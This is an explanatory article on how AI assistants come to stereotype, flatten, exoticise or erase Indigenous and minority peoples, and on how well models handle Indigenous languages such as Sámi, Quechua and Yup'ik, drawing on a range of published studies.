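# Representing small cultures and Indigenous languages in AI assistants without tokenism or distortion

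## How assistants learn about small cultures, and the ways they misrepresent them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn their grammar, facts and much of their tone from an enormous body of text, most of it from the web and most of it in English and a handful of other large languages. What an assistant can tell a user about a people therefore depends on who has written about them, how much, and in which language. The vast amount of text about the French and the Japanese is largely by French and Japanese authors. Far less text exists about the Sámi of northern Europe, and missionaries, ethnographers and travel writers wrote a good part of it.

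The United Nations has never adopted a single definition of Indigenous peoples. Its bodies consider several signs: the people identify themselves as Indigenous, descend from societies that held a territory before colonisers or the present state arrived, keep a strong tie to that land, and have little power in the state that now governs them. The United Nations (2026) counts more than 476 million Indigenous people, about 6.2 per cent of humanity, in thousands of communities. "Small culture" is a looser term that covers Indigenous peoples and also minorities such as the Sorbs of eastern Germany, whose own writing makes up a tiny part of what models learn from. Population alone doesn't decide what counts as small, since Igbo, in Nigeria, has tens of millions of speakers and is still a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or audio to train on.

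### Where a people drops out during training

Developers make an assistant in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a collection of trillions of tokens. For each token, the training program computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. As a result, the model becomes good at predicting whatever the text repeats often.

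Most developers start from some version of Common Crawl, a monthly sample of the open web that spreads outward from a list of addresses first crowdsourced in 2008. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers source their data, reports that this sample favours wikis, news sites and blogs, heavily in English, by the active minority of users who write most of what is online. A community whose stories are passed on in speech or held in a mission archive contributes almost nothing to the sample.

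Next, programs filter the pages. One guesses each page's language, another deletes duplicates, and a third discards pages it rates as low quality. In CCNet, a widely used pipeline, the quality filter is a small language model fitted to Wikipedia in each language. It scores each page by how well it predicts the text, and the pipeline discards pages it predicts too poorly. Ziems and colleagues note that this process loses low-resource languages because the language guesser is unreliable for them and a small model fitted to a tiny Wikipedia overfits. The remaining pages tend to read like an encyclopedia, neutral and in the third person. A transcript of an elder's story, full of repetition and dialect spelling, would presumably score poorly.

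Even text that gets through loses some information. Programs split text into tokens based on how often strings occur, and *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that culturally specific names and terms are split into fragments, which leaves the model with a less precise representation of them.

Models can also misrepresent a group because web text rarely records who wrote it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that a passage explicitly naming a group is as likely to come from an outsider as from a member. A model that relies on the group's name will then imitate what outsiders think of the group. They compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 identities in the United States. For some groups, most consistently non-binary people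 and people with impaired vision, the models sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like members. Asked about immigration in the voice of a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. None of the 16 identities was Indigenous, so applying the result to Indigenous groups is an inference, though the effect should be stronger where insiders have published less.

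Wang and colleagues also argue that the training loss itself flattens groups because it rewards likelier text, though a model that minimised this loss perfectly would reproduce all the views in its data, including rare ones, in proportion. The model's range of views narrows when there are too few examples of a rare view to learn it from, when developers set the model to pick its likeliest words, or during later training.

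A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on example requests paired with good replies, a step called instruction fine-tuning. Over half of the developers behind these datasets work in the United States or China. They often create the requests by putting existing test questions into templates, translating them, or having a larger model write them. A people can be left out at this stage because nobody wrote a request about it or in its language. Translation doesn't change what a request is about, so a question about baseball is still about baseball in the new language. It is less clear whether this stage also makes answers more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that such training can increase or reduce the variety of a model's answers, bringing it closer to that of the target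 text, depending on the model and the data.

There is a stronger case that preference training narrows an assistant's answers. People (or another model) compare two answers to the same request, and training pushes the assistant towards the kind that wins. The usual model of these choices, Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a single score *r* and sets the chance that answer A beats answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Because everyone's ratings feed into the same score, a few raters from a small community who disagree with all the others barely change it. The pool of raters can also be very small, as with the Chinese dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, which 28 people labelled. OpenAssistant drew over 13,000 volunteers and covered 35 languages, but half the material was in English and 89 per cent of the annotators identified as male. Raters also tend to favour the answer to which the pretrained model already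 assigned a higher probability, even when both are equally correct, so a score that captured their preferences perfectly would still reward the conventional reply. Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't help. Some projects recruit more widely, including PRISM, which sought out people from 33 under-represented countries, but recruiting by country doesn't necessarily reach the peoples within each one.

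Finally, the company running the assistant places a system prompt, a text of its own, before the user's message. It might tell the model to be brief, or to assume that the user is in Norway, in which case a Sámi user gets Norwegian defaults. The prompt doesn't change the model itself, so it can only draw on what the model learned in training. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) reviews studies which found that the values in a model's answers shift with the language and wording of the prompt, and with the mix of languages in pretraining. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which telling a model to take a particular culture's perspective reduced Western bias for most countries but sometimes introduced new biases. Researchers wrote those prompts for experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence about commercial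 system prompts.

The evidence for these losses comes from different datasets, most of them public. Companies publish little about the data behind their assistants, so no outsider can trace the data about one people through the development of a commercial product and see where it was lost.

### Speaking about a people, and working in its language

Complaints about assistants often merge two issues. One is how an assistant portrays a people, to anyone and in any language. The other is how well it works for someone who writes or speaks that people's language. Ziems and colleagues classify the first as representational harm and the second as quality-of-service harm.

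Fluency in a language and knowledge of its culture don't always go together. An assistant might give a fair account of Sámi history in English but garble a tax form in North Sámi, or write fluent North Sámi that describes Sámi life the way a tourist board would. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested this for Igbo, using questions drawn from indigenous cultural sources across six domains and verified by native speakers. Human raters judged cultural fidelity and richness separately from the quality of the language. The study found that fluency and cultural knowledge were sharply separate. Putting the questions in Igbo mostly lowered the language scores, and only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed better cultural knowledge when prompted in Igbo. The particular scores will date quickly, but the reason for measuring the two separately will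 last longer, because a single "Igbo score" would have hidden the difference.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy, since more North Sámi text in training might improve service to Sámi speakers but do nothing for the English answers from which most outsiders learn about them. The two problems still overlap. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) point out that a system that fails speakers of a minority variety also treats that variety as illegitimate, which is a problem of portrayal.

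### Why a country makes a poor stand-in for a culture

Researchers can't measure culture directly, so they use a proxy. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of the field's datasets and methods, found that 72.8 per cent of papers used language as the main proxy, 22.2 per cent used a country or region, and 5 per cent used something else. Among papers that used geography and studied ten groups or fewer, about half included the United States and India, while 70 of the 79 places appeared in five papers or fewer.

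Country labels can obscure small peoples. By common estimates, about one person in a hundred in Norway is Sámi, so a good survey of 1,000 people there will include about ten, too few to have much effect on the national average. The same problem arises in Sweden, Finland and Russia, where Sámi people also live. A model could match all four national averages exactly and still match no Sámi community. The label "Australian" obscures even more variety. AIhub's *How AI images are flattening Indigenous cultures* (2025) notes that Australia has over 250 Indigenous languages, each belonging to a particular place and people, so even "Indigenous Australian" groups many distinct peoples together.

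AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 cultural benchmarks from an anthropological perspective and identified six recurring faults, including confusing nation states with cultural boundaries. They argue that anthropologists treat culture as something people enact and dispute, which no set of national traits can capture. Benchmarks still do this largely because value surveys and lists of known stereotypes are sorted by country, and because a country is easy to put in a prompt.

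Language is not a reliable proxy for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a health question in Spanish, which might come from a physician in Madrid or a community health worker in rural Oaxaca. The health worker may well be Zapotec or Mixtec, and their Spanish may not show it. Many Indigenous people mainly speak the dominant language of their country. Proxies can still be useful, and *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) treats them as partial windows on how people live and communicate. That seems right, as long as nobody assumes that a result about Norway applies to everyone there.

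### Telling the distortions apart

Writers on this subject use half a dozen words for misrepresentation, often interchangeably. To see how their meanings differ, suppose a user asks for a short story about a Sámi nurse in Tromsø, a city in northern Norway.

A stereotype is a fixed, over-general belief about a group. The assistant relies on one when it assumes in its story that the nurse's parents herd reindeer, although most Sámi do not. Flattening means presenting a varied group as if its members were all alike, and it may take many answers to notice. If a user asks for the story twenty times and every nurse has the same grandmother and the same opinion of wind farms, the assistant has flattened the group, even if each story would be accurate about somebody.

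Exoticism exaggerates a few striking features of a culture and sacrifices accuracy, whatever the request was about. For example, an assistant might dress a Sámi nurse in an embroidered *gákti*, the traditional Sámi dress, and keep the nurse in it after the user has asked for hospital scrubs. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) uses this persistence to distinguish exoticism from ordinary stereotyping. In the pictures it studied, Indigenous Americans still wore feathered headgear when the prompt asked for caps. The paper's evidence concerns images, but its definition applies easily enough to text.

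A caricature exaggerates the traits thought to distinguish a group and ignores the individual and the situation. For example, an assistant playing a Sámi nurse might answer a question about the new shift rota by talking only about ancestral land. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) tests for caricature in two steps. It first checks whether a classifier can tell the persona's answers on a topic from those of an unmarked "person", and if not, it finds no caricature. Otherwise, it places the answers on a scale where 0 matches the unmarked person discussing the topic and 1 matches the persona with no topic. When GPT-4 answered as a non-binary person about computers, it wrote about identity. The test allows for real differences between groups. A Sámi nurse may have distinctive views on land use, and expressing them does not by itself make an answer a caricature.

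Tokenism adds visible signs of a culture to content that its knowledge, values and people have not shaped. A story about a Sámi nurse might name her Máret and give her reindeer stew for lunch, but otherwise be just as suitable for a nurse in Ohio. Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, call this technique templated localization: local names, foods and places go into a story that is otherwise the same for every culture. They illustrate it with two stories that differ only in their nouns, in which an American boy and an Indian boy each get too much change after buying a snack and go back to return it. In their contrasting story, a tired Mumbai auto-rickshaw driver who is nearly home turns round in traffic to return a passenger's bag. To detect templates, they remove the words that best distinguish each nationality and measure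 how much the remaining texts repeat one another. In the five models they tested, these texts repeated one another more than the original stories did. They grant that a template is sometimes the right choice, when the aim is to keep the content and make it more relatable. An arithmetic problem would be one example.

Tokenism also has an older sense, which concerns how people are included. *Beyond Representation* (Jackson, Power and colleagues, 2026), which is about nursing research, describes it as inclusion that doesn't change who has authority, as when a team brings in an Indigenous researcher after it has settled the questions and methods. An AI company could do the same with a panel of community reviewers. Either kind of tokenism can occur without the other, since a panel with no power might happen to improve the stories.

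Erasure occurs when an assistant's answer plays down a people, language or history compared with a better answer it could reasonably have given. In the story, the nurse's grandmother "never got round to" teaching her children Sámi, with no hint of why.

An answer can also simply be wrong. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) asked 24 people from across India to mark problems in stories about their own regions, and sorted the problems into seven kinds. Two were clichés and oversimplification, and the other five were cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, factual errors, faulty language and lapses of logic. One story served *khakhra*, a Gujarati snack that people buy ready to eat, as a freshly cooked breakfast. The participants all came from one academic institution and most were in their twenties, so villagers or elders might have found different problems.

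### When does an omission count as erasure?

Erasure is the hardest of these charges to prove because every answer leaves things out. Liu and colleagues list six things a critic has to specify before making the charge. In their definition, an object of analysis that ought to reflect some base knowledge erases a target when it gives that target less emphasis than an alternative does, and the alternative does less to reproduce a set of background conditions.

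An invented case shows the parts at work. A user asks an assistant why many Sámi people in Norway do not speak a Sámi language. The assistant replies: "As northern Norway modernised, many Sámi families switched to Norwegian, and the Sámi languages gradually declined. Today Sámi culture lives on in reindeer herding, colourful clothing and joik." (Joik is a Sámi form of song.)

| Component | What the critic must state | In the Sámi answer |
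|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the answer plays down | The Norwegian state's part in the loss of the languages |
| Object of analysis | Where to look for it | This one answer |
| Background conditions | The unjust pattern that an answer should not repeat | Roughly a century of forced assimilation, and the habit of describing its results as natural decline |
| Base knowledge | What the answer ought to draw on | Published history, including work in Norwegian and Sámi |
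| Alternative | A better answer | One of similar length that names the policy |
| De-emphasis | How the two answers differ | Verbs with no one behind them; space spent on clothing and song |

The alternative might read: "From the mid-1800s the Norwegian state set out to make the Sámi speak Norwegian. Schools restricted Sámi for generations, and many parents stopped passing it on." This is no longer than the original, so lack of space doesn't justify the original wording. The difference is largely grammatical. In the original, families "switched" and languages "declined", as though nobody had caused it. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, comparing a news summary in which a man "died in an officer-involved shooting" with one in which police officers shot and killed him.

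The target in the Sámi case is a state's conduct, but the answer harms the Sámi by making it look as if they had given up their languages. Liu and colleagues allow for this, citing work that shows how accounts of language endangerment leave out colonial states and so wrongly attribute agency to Indigenous communities. Another critic could choose a different target, such as the people who speak and teach Sámi today, and would need a different alternative. The answer about schools would not satisfy that critic either.

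Whether an omission is the assistant's fault can depend on which sources it is expected to use. If the user had asked for a summary of an article that never mentioned schools, the assistant would have had no duty to mention them, and any complaint should be about the article. When no article is supplied, users may fairly expect a general-purpose assistant to draw on writing in Norwegian or Sámi, even if its makers trained it mostly on English. A lack of training data in those languages may explain an omission, but it doesn't excuse it.

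One objection is that anyone can fault any answer by inventing a better one. Liu and colleagues accept that the judgement is normative, but their scheme requires the critic to name the pattern, give evidence for it (such as the 2023 report by Norway's truth and reconciliation commission on the assimilation policy), and write out the answer that should have appeared. A defender can then dispute a particular step. The scheme does not settle who gets to write the better answer, which for an Indigenous people is a question of authority over their own history.

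The choice of alternative also affects what a developer would fix. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine earlier papers on erasure in language technology and found that these papers rarely spelled out a better alternative. One study compared how much models wrote about culture for different countries, and Liu and colleagues inferred that its implied ideal was an equal amount for each. By that standard, adding another sentence about joik could improve the invented answer about the Sámi.

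## How current models portray Indigenous and minority peoples

Critics who accuse a model of erasure are comparing its output with a better answer they have in mind. Researchers who want numbers therefore usually take a simpler measurement, changing one part of a prompt and recording how much of the output changes.

### Pictures that stay the same whatever people are doing

Ghosh and colleagues define exoticism by features that persist regardless of the request, and they tested whether such features persist in generated images. They asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator first released in 2022, for a person from each of 16 countries at home, at work, cooking, getting groceries, hiking, or playing tennis, golf or soccer. They generated 25 images for each prompt. They also made baseline images from prompts that named no activity, such as "Person from Egypt".

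A program called CLIP turned each image into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). In this study it ran from 0, for very different images, to 1, for identical ones. Two sample images that differed in clothes and background scored 0.37, and two that differed only in background scored 0.91. The lower the score against the baseline, the more asking for a hike or a round of golf changed the picture.

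The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia averaged 0.40. The other thirteen countries, all in the global South, averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.63 for Colombia to 0.88 for Papua New Guinea. British people wore aprons to cook and polo shirts to play golf, while people from Papua New Guinea, most of whom are Indigenous, appeared shirtless in face paint even on a flight or buying groceries.

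The score measures how similar the images are to each other, not whether they are accurate. A country whose people always appeared in business suits would also score high, and backgrounds affect the score as well as clothes. The researchers had to look at the images to tell that the clothing was wrong for the activity. A generator's most typical picture is also not the one people expect. In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) had 133 people choose and rank Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" by how well they matched expectations. The picture that people most often ranked near the top was 40th out of 50 in average similarity to the rest.

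The exoticism study's findings on Indigenous people in rich countries come from the researchers' reading of the images rather than from scores. Adding the word "Indigenous" to prompts about Americans and Australians produced traditional dress for every activity. Indigenous Americans wore feathered headgear even when the prompt asked for caps. Americans at work sat at desks, while Indigenous people at work handled sticks in the countryside. For a prompt about Parliament, the images showed Americans in a chamber and Indigenous Americans around a fire, although Indigenous politicians sit in both the US Congress and the Australian Parliament.

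These prompts named no particular nation, so the results show how the generator depicts "Indigenous" people as a general category. A prompt for a Navajo accountant might produce better or worse images. The study did test groups within India. The generator showed a Muslim surgeon in a prayer cap instead of a surgical cap, and it repeatedly showed people from the northeastern states in red, though the researchers could only guess why.

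Most of the pictures came from Stable Diffusion, with a few from DALL-E 3, OpenAI's 2023 generator, for comparison. Both models are now old, so the scores don't directly measure the image tools in today's assistants.

### The same story with the names changed

Bhatt and colleagues kept the topic fixed and varied the nationality. They asked five models for a children's story in English on each of 125 topics, for a child of each of 193 nationalities. Most of the topics, such as corruption and recognition, came from established frameworks for comparing values across cultures, so the stories could reasonably be expected to differ by nationality. Each model wrote five stories per prompt, for a total of 120,625.

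The first step finds the words that carry the nationality. For each word *w* and nationality *c*, the researchers calculated normalised pointwise mutual information:

log [ p(w,c) / (p(w) p(c)) ] / −log p(w,c)

The result is 0 when a word is no more common in stories for that nationality than elsewhere, and it approaches 1 when the two always occur together. The researchers then blanked out words from the top of each nationality's list until a classifier could no longer tell which country a story was for. The classifier scored 0.97 out of 1 on the intact stories from GPT-4o mini, where guessing would score 0.005. It did no better than guessing once the top 11 per cent of the vocabulary was blanked out. Across the five models, that percentage ranged from 9 to 17. Blanking out random words reduced the classifier's score more slowly.

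Those percentages refer to distinct words, not story length. They also depend on the classifier, which was trained on intact stories and could rely on names like Arjun and Haruto. A classifier trained on the blanked-out stories might have detected subtler differences, and the second step suggests that some remained.

That step compares what is left of the stories without culture-specific words, such as names and foods. "Haruto ate ramen after school" and "Lucas ate feijoada after school" both become "___ ate ___ after school". To measure the similarity between whole stories, Bhatt and colleagues listed every four-word sequence in each and divided the number that two stories shared by the number that appeared in either.

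| Model | Vocabulary removed | Overlap between nationalities, intact stories | Overlap after removal | Overlap after removal, as a share of that within one nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 2.99% | 3.76% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 1.61% | 2.06% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.75% | 1.25% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.93% | 1.25% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 2.18% | 2.82% | 74% |

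Overlap rose more than it did when the researchers removed the same number of random words. In one shared frame, stories for 163 nationalities sent the child to a school called "___ Academy" or "___ Elementary". The missing word was Maplewood for Canada, Sakura for Japan and Hanbok, a traditional dress, for South Korea.

Even after removal, two stories for different countries shared less than 4% of their four-word sequences, so the models were not reusing one text with the nouns swapped. The last column is better evidence for a template, because a story for a Brazilian child was nearly as similar to one for a Japanese child as to another for a Brazilian child. The method also doesn't measure plot, so two stories with the same plot in different words would count as different, and the true amount of repetition could be higher.

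The local words, or markers, were seldom insulting. Bhatt and colleagues checked them against a list of known stereotypes, and under 2 per cent of GPT-4o mini's markers were on it even for Australia, the worst-scoring country. Of the 61 countries with any match, 19 had markers that raters found offensive on average, mostly in Africa and West Asia. An inoffensive story can still be inaccurate, and someone has to read it to find out. Indian readers recruited by Bhagat and colleagues marked over 2,900 misrepresentations in 540 stories, an average of more than five per story.

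All five models in the template study are now old, and none was the strongest of its time. The study also covered only nationalities, not the peoples within each country.

### Who appears when the prompt names no people

Both studies named a group in the prompt. Some omissions only show up when the user leaves the choice to the model.

In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) asked PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, for travel advice. The prompts, such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?", covered seven interests, including museums, history and a spiritual journey. None of the 280 answers recommended a city in Polynesia, Melanesia, Micronesia, the Caribbean, Central Asia, or western, central or eastern Africa. London was the only city recommended in Northern Europe, so none of the answers recommended a Nordic city.

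Asking for a city puts the Pacific islands at a disadvantage, since they have few large ones. But Auckland, often called the world's largest Polynesian city, never came up either. Each answer can be reasonable on its own, as Paris is for someone who likes art, so the omission is visible only across many answers. Qadri and colleagues argue that evening out how often places are suggested would not be enough, because how models describe a place also matters.

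In a separate test, Qadri and colleagues studied 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities by the older model, PaLM. Eleven contractors in India marked the descriptions for themes such as culture, history and the economy in December 2022. Eight of the ten cities with the most mentions of culture were Western, while nine of the ten with the fewest were in Africa or Asia. Descriptions of African cities were more likely to discuss the economy than descriptions of cities on any other continent. The researchers call this erasure by simplification. They concede that such raters may not know the places well, and both models they tested are long out of date.

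Studies of how models write about named Indigenous peoples are harder to find. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024), the largest of those considered here, uses 500,000 very short stories collected between August and November 2023 from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The 100 prompts described everyday American scenes at school, at work and between friends, partners or siblings, without mentioning ethnicity. Half the prompts put one character in a stronger position, as in "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need", and the rest had no difference in power between the characters.

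For most groups, Shieh and colleagues inferred ethnicity from first names, but the models hardly ever used names likely to belong to Native Americans. The researchers instead searched for words such as "Native American" and "Inuit", and for the names of particular nations, most of which never appeared. "Native American" appeared 109 times, or about once in every 4,600 stories. In 68 of those cases, it was only a classroom history topic. Native American characters held the stronger position in 19 stories, and in 18 of them they were teaching someone an old-fashioned hobby. In one, Dale teaches his curious friend from New York to make dreamcatchers, with talk of ancestors and sacred feathers.

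Of 13 mentions of "Inuit", 12 referred to sick patients. GPT-4 wrote about a doctor named James who treats a nameless elder by lantern light in a remote Alaskan village. The elder never speaks and thanks James with a smile. The prompt asked for an American doctor. The Inuit of Alaska are Americans, so the prompt allowed the model to make James Inuit.

Thirteen mentions are too few to estimate a precise rate, but their scarcity is itself a result. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) examined 47 stories that mentioned Native Americans, and over 75 per cent treated them as historical objects of study. Its prompts had the same wording as those used by Shieh and colleagues, so the two sets of stories may overlap. The paper also found that successful Native American students appeared as rare exceptions. One story introduces Ben, who is good at economics, by saying that he "defied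 stereotypes", which flatters him but presents his success as surprising.

The same prompts are less reliable as a test of how models treat foreigners. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, re-examined the 500,000 stories and added 292,500 from GPT-4.1 nano. They report that minoritised nationalities appeared over fifty times as often in subordinate roles as in dominant ones. The prompts for the older stories made the stronger character American, which left mainly the weaker role for anyone else. To correct for this, the newer prompts gave the stronger role to each of 195 nationalities in turn, and the bias towards the United States persisted. However, only 172 of the new stories included a foreign character, so this check rests on a small fraction of the new material.

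### Tests of newer models

Research on newer models is patchy. *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of how training shapes models, points out that the field has no systematic way to measure which cultures are most prone to erasure or distortion. Recent studies each test something different, and none can be compared with the 2023 counts to show whether portrayals of Native Americans have improved.

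*Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner. The study gave three small models 300 personas that varied by race, gender, income and age, and had the models answer psychological questionnaires as each persona. On an aggression scale from 29 to 145, Ministral-14B's Indigenous male personas scored 32.5 points higher than otherwise identical White male personas. The gap was 10.3 points in Qwen 3.5-9B, whose answers were less consistent from run to run, and 3 points in GPT-5-nano, which was too small to be reliable.

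Ministral's large gap came mostly from its White personas. Averaged over gender, income and age, Indigenous personas scored between 103 and 108 in all three models, while White personas scored 76 in Ministral and about 95 in the other two. Ministral and Qwen also made Indigenous personas more submissive than White ones, which is an odd combination with aggression. Low-income personas showed the same combination in every model, and the researchers interpreted it there as a general mark of low status. These results come from a questionnaire, so they don't show how a companion with one of these personas would talk to a user.

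The most direct evidence on recent large models concerns peoples whose homelands cross a border. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) studied nine such peoples on China's southwestern frontier, including the Hani, whose relatives in Thailand are known as Akha. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 eleven open questions about each people, in English and Chinese, to look for what they call identity ossification, in which a model reduces a cross-border people to a minority of one state.

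About a third of the 396 answers showed at least one form of ossification. The rate was 10.1 per cent for GPT-5.1 in English and 62.6 per cent for DeepSeek in Chinese. Some answers described a people mainly as one of China's 56 official ethnic groups. In 14 answers, all from DeepSeek, the language of state minority policy replaced the cultural content. The models often gave ossified answers even when they had correctly answered a separate yes-or-no question about the tie across the border, so missing facts don't seem to be the main cause.

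An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of nine human annotators, each of whom belonged to the people concerned and had training in ethnology. Whether a one-country answer is a distortion depends on the question. Someone who asks in Chinese about the Dai may only want to know about the Dai in China. The charge of distortion is much stronger when the question is about a shared tradition and the model denies that there is one, as happened with the Hani and Akha.

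Sun and colleagues repeated the test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three showed more ossification in Chinese than in English, and again knowing the fact did not predict a better answer. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) also found differences between languages in *StereoTales*, an analysis of over 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages. Harmful stereotypes were mostly specific to one language or cultural region, and shifted towards groups that face prejudice there.

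Sun and colleagues suggest trying their method next on the Sámi. They caution that the effect of Chinese may come partly from the official category Chinese has for each people, rather than from the language itself. Comparing answers about the Sámi in Norwegian, Russian and North Sámi would help separate the two.

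## How well current models understand and write Indigenous languages

Comparing a model's answers in Norwegian and North Sámi only makes sense if the model can write North Sámi. Whether models can write most Indigenous languages is still in doubt. Researchers have tested models in a few dozen of these languages, but mostly older models, and some of the tests are unreliable.

### What makes these languages hard

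Text in Indigenous languages is scarce. Lucas, Burgueño and colleagues (2025) measured the online presence of seven languages in *The Performance of Artificial Intelligence in the Use of Indigenous American Languages*, a report for the Inter-American Development Bank. About one web page in twenty is in Spanish, but only about one in 125,000 is in Guaraní, the best represented of the seven. Quechua has around seven million speakers but only 40 Wikipedia editors, while Basque, with a tenth as many speakers, has 751.

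The text that does exist can be lopsided. For many small languages, the longest document online is a translation of the New Testament, so a model's training data contains the word for "shepherd" far more often than the word for "invoice". Dialects and competing spellings make the data sparser still, because a model processes a word with three spellings as three rare words. Language-detection programs also confuse neighbouring languages. Lucas and colleagues note that they often mistake modern Tupi-Guarani, spoken in Brazil, for Paraguayan Guaraní.

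Many of these languages also pack a whole sentence into one word. *Central Yup'ik and Machine Translation of Low-Resource Polysynthetic Languages* (2020) gives an example from Yup'ik, an Alaskan relative of Inuktitut. The word *pissuryullrunrituk* has five meaningful parts and means "the two did not want to go hunting".

| Part | pissur | yu | llru | nrit | uk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | hunt | want to | (past) | not | they two |

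Speakers build such words as they need them, so a large share of the words in any collection occur only once, as *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) explains. Splitting words into tokens is supposed to help, since a model can learn a recurring piece even if the whole word is new to it. But a tokenizer fitted mostly to English might cut the word like this (the split is illustrative, and real tokenizers differ):

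p · iss · ury · ull · run · rit · uk

Only the last of the seven tokens matches a meaningful part of the Yup'ik. The token "run", for example, joins the end of the past marker to the beginning of "not". Seven tokens is not many for the equivalent of an eight-word English sentence, but these splits make the grammar harder to learn. To learn how Yup'ik negates a verb, the model has to find a pattern across fragments that change depending on what is next to them, and it has very little text to learn from.

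A script missing from a model's vocabulary makes things worse. Many people write Inuktitut in syllabics, where one character usually stands for a syllable. *Extending the Subwording Model of Multilingual Pretrained Models for New Languages* (2022) found no syllabics in the tokenizer of mBART-50, a translation model, although the tokenizer had 250,000 pieces drawn from 100 languages. Most Inuktitut text would therefore have reached the model as "unknown". Newer tokenizers usually fall back on bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. Each syllabic character takes three bytes, so the six-character name of the language, ᐃᓄᒃᑎᑐᑦ, could take up to 18 tokens. The extra tokens make requests slower and more expensive and leave less room for the rest of the conversation.

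### Seven languages of the Americas

Lucas and colleagues asked five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write an article, write an email and summarise a document in each language. They made each request once briefly and once in detail, producing 30 replies per language. About 54 per cent of the replies looked correct. Another 35 per cent were in Spanish or English, and the rest mixed languages or repeated a phrase in a loop. On average, replies were little more than a quarter as long as Spanish ones.

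The researchers also worked with interpreters to score expression, understanding and cultural fit on a scale where Spanish is 10. They published overall scores for five of the seven.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 601 | 4.62% | 10 |
| Catalan | 10.0 | 0.20% | 8.58 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.04% | 6.92 |
| Quechua | 7.0 | 0.0006% | 3.72 |
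| Nahuatl | 1.8 | none recorded | 3.42 |
| Guaraní | 6.5 | 0.0008% | 2.77 |
| Aymara | 1.9 | 0.0001% | 2.53 |
| K'iche' | 1.1 | none recorded | 1.25 |

The choice of language also changed how the models portrayed the world. Asked in Quechua how the world was created, they mentioned Pachamama, the earth mother, and the sun god, but this proves little because the question invites a creation story in any language. Their responses to a question about the current date are harder to excuse. They rarely answered, and the few times a model placed itself in a period, it named the age of the Incas, Maya or Aztecs. The models also described documents about crafts in about 50 per cent more depth than financial or legal ones, so a Quechua speaker with a tax question would get less detailed help.

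These scores probably understate what the models could do, because the researchers machine-translated the requests into each language. They chose the translator whose output translated back into Spanish most accurately, but a garbled request can still produce a bad answer. The Quechua requests also contained Spanish words for things like "email", which may have led some models to reply in Spanish.

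### Is it the number of speakers, the grammar or the text?

*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested whether complicated grammar is the main obstacle for models, in which case more data might help less than hoped. Six models and 160 people formed the plurals of 30 invented words, such as "sottle", in English, Spanish, Greek or Catalan. Both the number of speakers and the complexity of the grammar predicted the models' accuracy, but the number of speakers predicted it better.

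With four languages, though, the two explanations predict almost the same ranking. Both put English first and Spanish second, and they differ only on whether third place goes to Greek, which has more speakers, or Catalan, which has simpler grammar by the researchers' measure. The models did better in Greek. Several of the same researchers then tested reading comprehension in 12 languages, and all three of their models did better in Catalan than in Greek (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*). GPT-4o scored 92 per cent in Catalan, 82 in English and 72 in Greek. The best predictor of performance in that study was a language's closeness to Spanish.

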